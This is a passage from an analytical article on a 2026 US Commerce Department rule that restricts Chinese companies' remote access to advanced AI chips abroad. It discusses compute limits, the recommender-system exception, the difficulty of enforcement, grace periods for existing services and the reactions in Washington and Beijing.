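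The reseller's customers count because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access. It also covers computing supplied "for" a Chinese company, which could include a contractor in Singapore training a model on the company's behalf. The operator has a contract with the reseller or contractor and may not know of the company that benefits.

Ownership checks may also fail to settle whether a company counts as Chinese under the rule. BIS expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or a D:5 country, but the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Checks could reveal that a start-up moved its head office from Hangzhou to Singapore but left most of its engineers in China, or that a Singapore company has a Chinese investor with 30 percent of the shares and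 two board seats.

Cloud companies also constantly move work between machines and sites to keep their chips busy. A Chinese customer might be entitled to use up to 1,000 chips but normally use 300, and the operator would have to decide which number to count. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make the total easier to calculate but sacrifice some of the efficiency that makes cloud computing cheap.

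The same definition may help a customer avoid the limit. Since the limit applies to one data center or a linked group, a company could rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators, 3,500 in total, without any of the five exceeding it. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model this way, but the company could easily serve a finished model to its users from all five.

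### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies run some of the world's largest recommender systems, and many of their users live outside China, so a ban on renting chips for this purpose would have disrupted a lot of ordinary business.

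The exception covers access only for recommender systems and carries reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An operator relying on it therefore has to know what its customer's chips are computing. ByteDance, for example, uses recommendation models in its video apps and also develops large language models. Both kinds of model need training and run on the same chips, and the classifiers that Ansari describes could not distinguish between them.

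An operator could ask the customer to describe its software, or could limit which programs the customer runs. Asking relies on the customer's honesty, and limiting programs would require close supervision that most customers would resist. BIS's exception made the rule less harmful to trade, but it also made part of the rule depend on use, the hardest of the four facts to verify.

### What BIS could observe

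An inspection or location check might reveal that an H200 has been smuggled to Shenzhen, but it could miss a violation of the remote access rule, because every chip is where the data center's paperwork says it should be. For example, an inspector could count all 2,000 H200s in a data center and match their serial numbers without learning that a Chinese company was using 900 of them.

Power readings would not help much either, since the chips would draw about the same amount for a permitted customer.

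BIS will get some information from the rule itself. It should learn customers' names from license applications, and the number of chips American companies are receiving in the five countries from the monthly reports. It should also be able to identify at least some of the Chinese companies renting on a large scale from the reports on recommender systems. All of this information comes from companies that decide to comply, and an operator hiding a customer has no reason to apply for a license. Independent auditors could check what companies report once BIS has an accreditation system for auditors.

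BIS learns about some remote users in advance under the conditions for selling H200s to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026). Under the November rule, however, an operator that believes it is below the limit may never have to tell BIS who its customers are.

The "knowledge" standard makes enforcement harder. Someone selling chips to a new data center may not know who will rent them three years later, and the operator may not know either. Prosecutors can argue that a supplier ignored a high probability that Chinese companies would use the chips. That argument is strong if the data center's only customer is Alibaba, but much weaker if the data center has 200 customers, a few of them resellers.

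BIS has more power over operators that need to keep buying American chips. It can put a company on the Entity List or refuse its next license, and a cloud company that cannot get the newest chips will lose customers. An operator that has already filled its data center has less to fear for a few years.

### Existing services and the argument about the past

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests BIS expects to punish them mainly by withholding new chips, although it does not rule out other penalties.

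Shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

Operators could also face questions about chips they installed years ago, even if they thought their rental business was lawful. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made several assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm calls these assertions significant but contestable, and advises companies to reassess their enforcement risk.

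The older license requirement leaves some room for argument. In its May guidance, BIS said it covers chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. If an operator bought 5,000 chips solely to fulfill a contract with Alibaba, BIS could say the chips were "for" Alibaba even though Alibaba never received them.

The operator would have a good reply. BIS had maintained since 2009 that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, and companies invested on that basis. Wiley Rein states that before the November rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving such customers remote access. BIS also described section 744.24 as a new control, which would have been largely unnecessary if the old one already covered the same rentals. The operator's case would be weaker if the data center was a front for its customer, with the customer paying for the chips and deciding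 how to use them. BIS might then argue that the customer had effectively bought the chips.

### Why the government acted, and the response

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by saying that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run models for military and intelligence work. Its examples included cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction. It called the control "a logical extension" of the existing restriction on selling chips to the same companies.

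This argument is reasonable but incomplete. If the United States wants to limit the computing power available to a Chinese developer, it makes little sense to stop the developer from buying chips but let it rent the same ones. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) indicates that BIS gave no estimate of how much computing power restricted users had obtained through rentals. Without that estimate, it will be difficult to tell later how much the rule achieved.

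BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS announced the rule the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Huang and Megaspeed.

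Commerce also skipped the usual step of publishing a draft for comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act to do this. The 132-page rule took effect three days after its release. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus on the 12 million limit and how computing power is added up across sites. If BIS accepts their criticisms, it will have only four weeks to change the rule before the deadline for existing services.

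In Congress, John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step that would help protect America's lead in AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

China objected the day after the announcement. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally but did not specify any, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Beijing objects when Washington restricts Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, even though it has discouraged those companies from importing H200s. The two policies are compatible if China wants its companies to use foreign computing power temporarily without making its domestic data centers dependent on Nvidia.

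Chinese companies that rent chips abroad can now ask their suppliers to apply for licenses, divide their work among unconnected data centers, or move it to China and use Huawei's chips. Some may also try to conceal their identity by renting through resellers.
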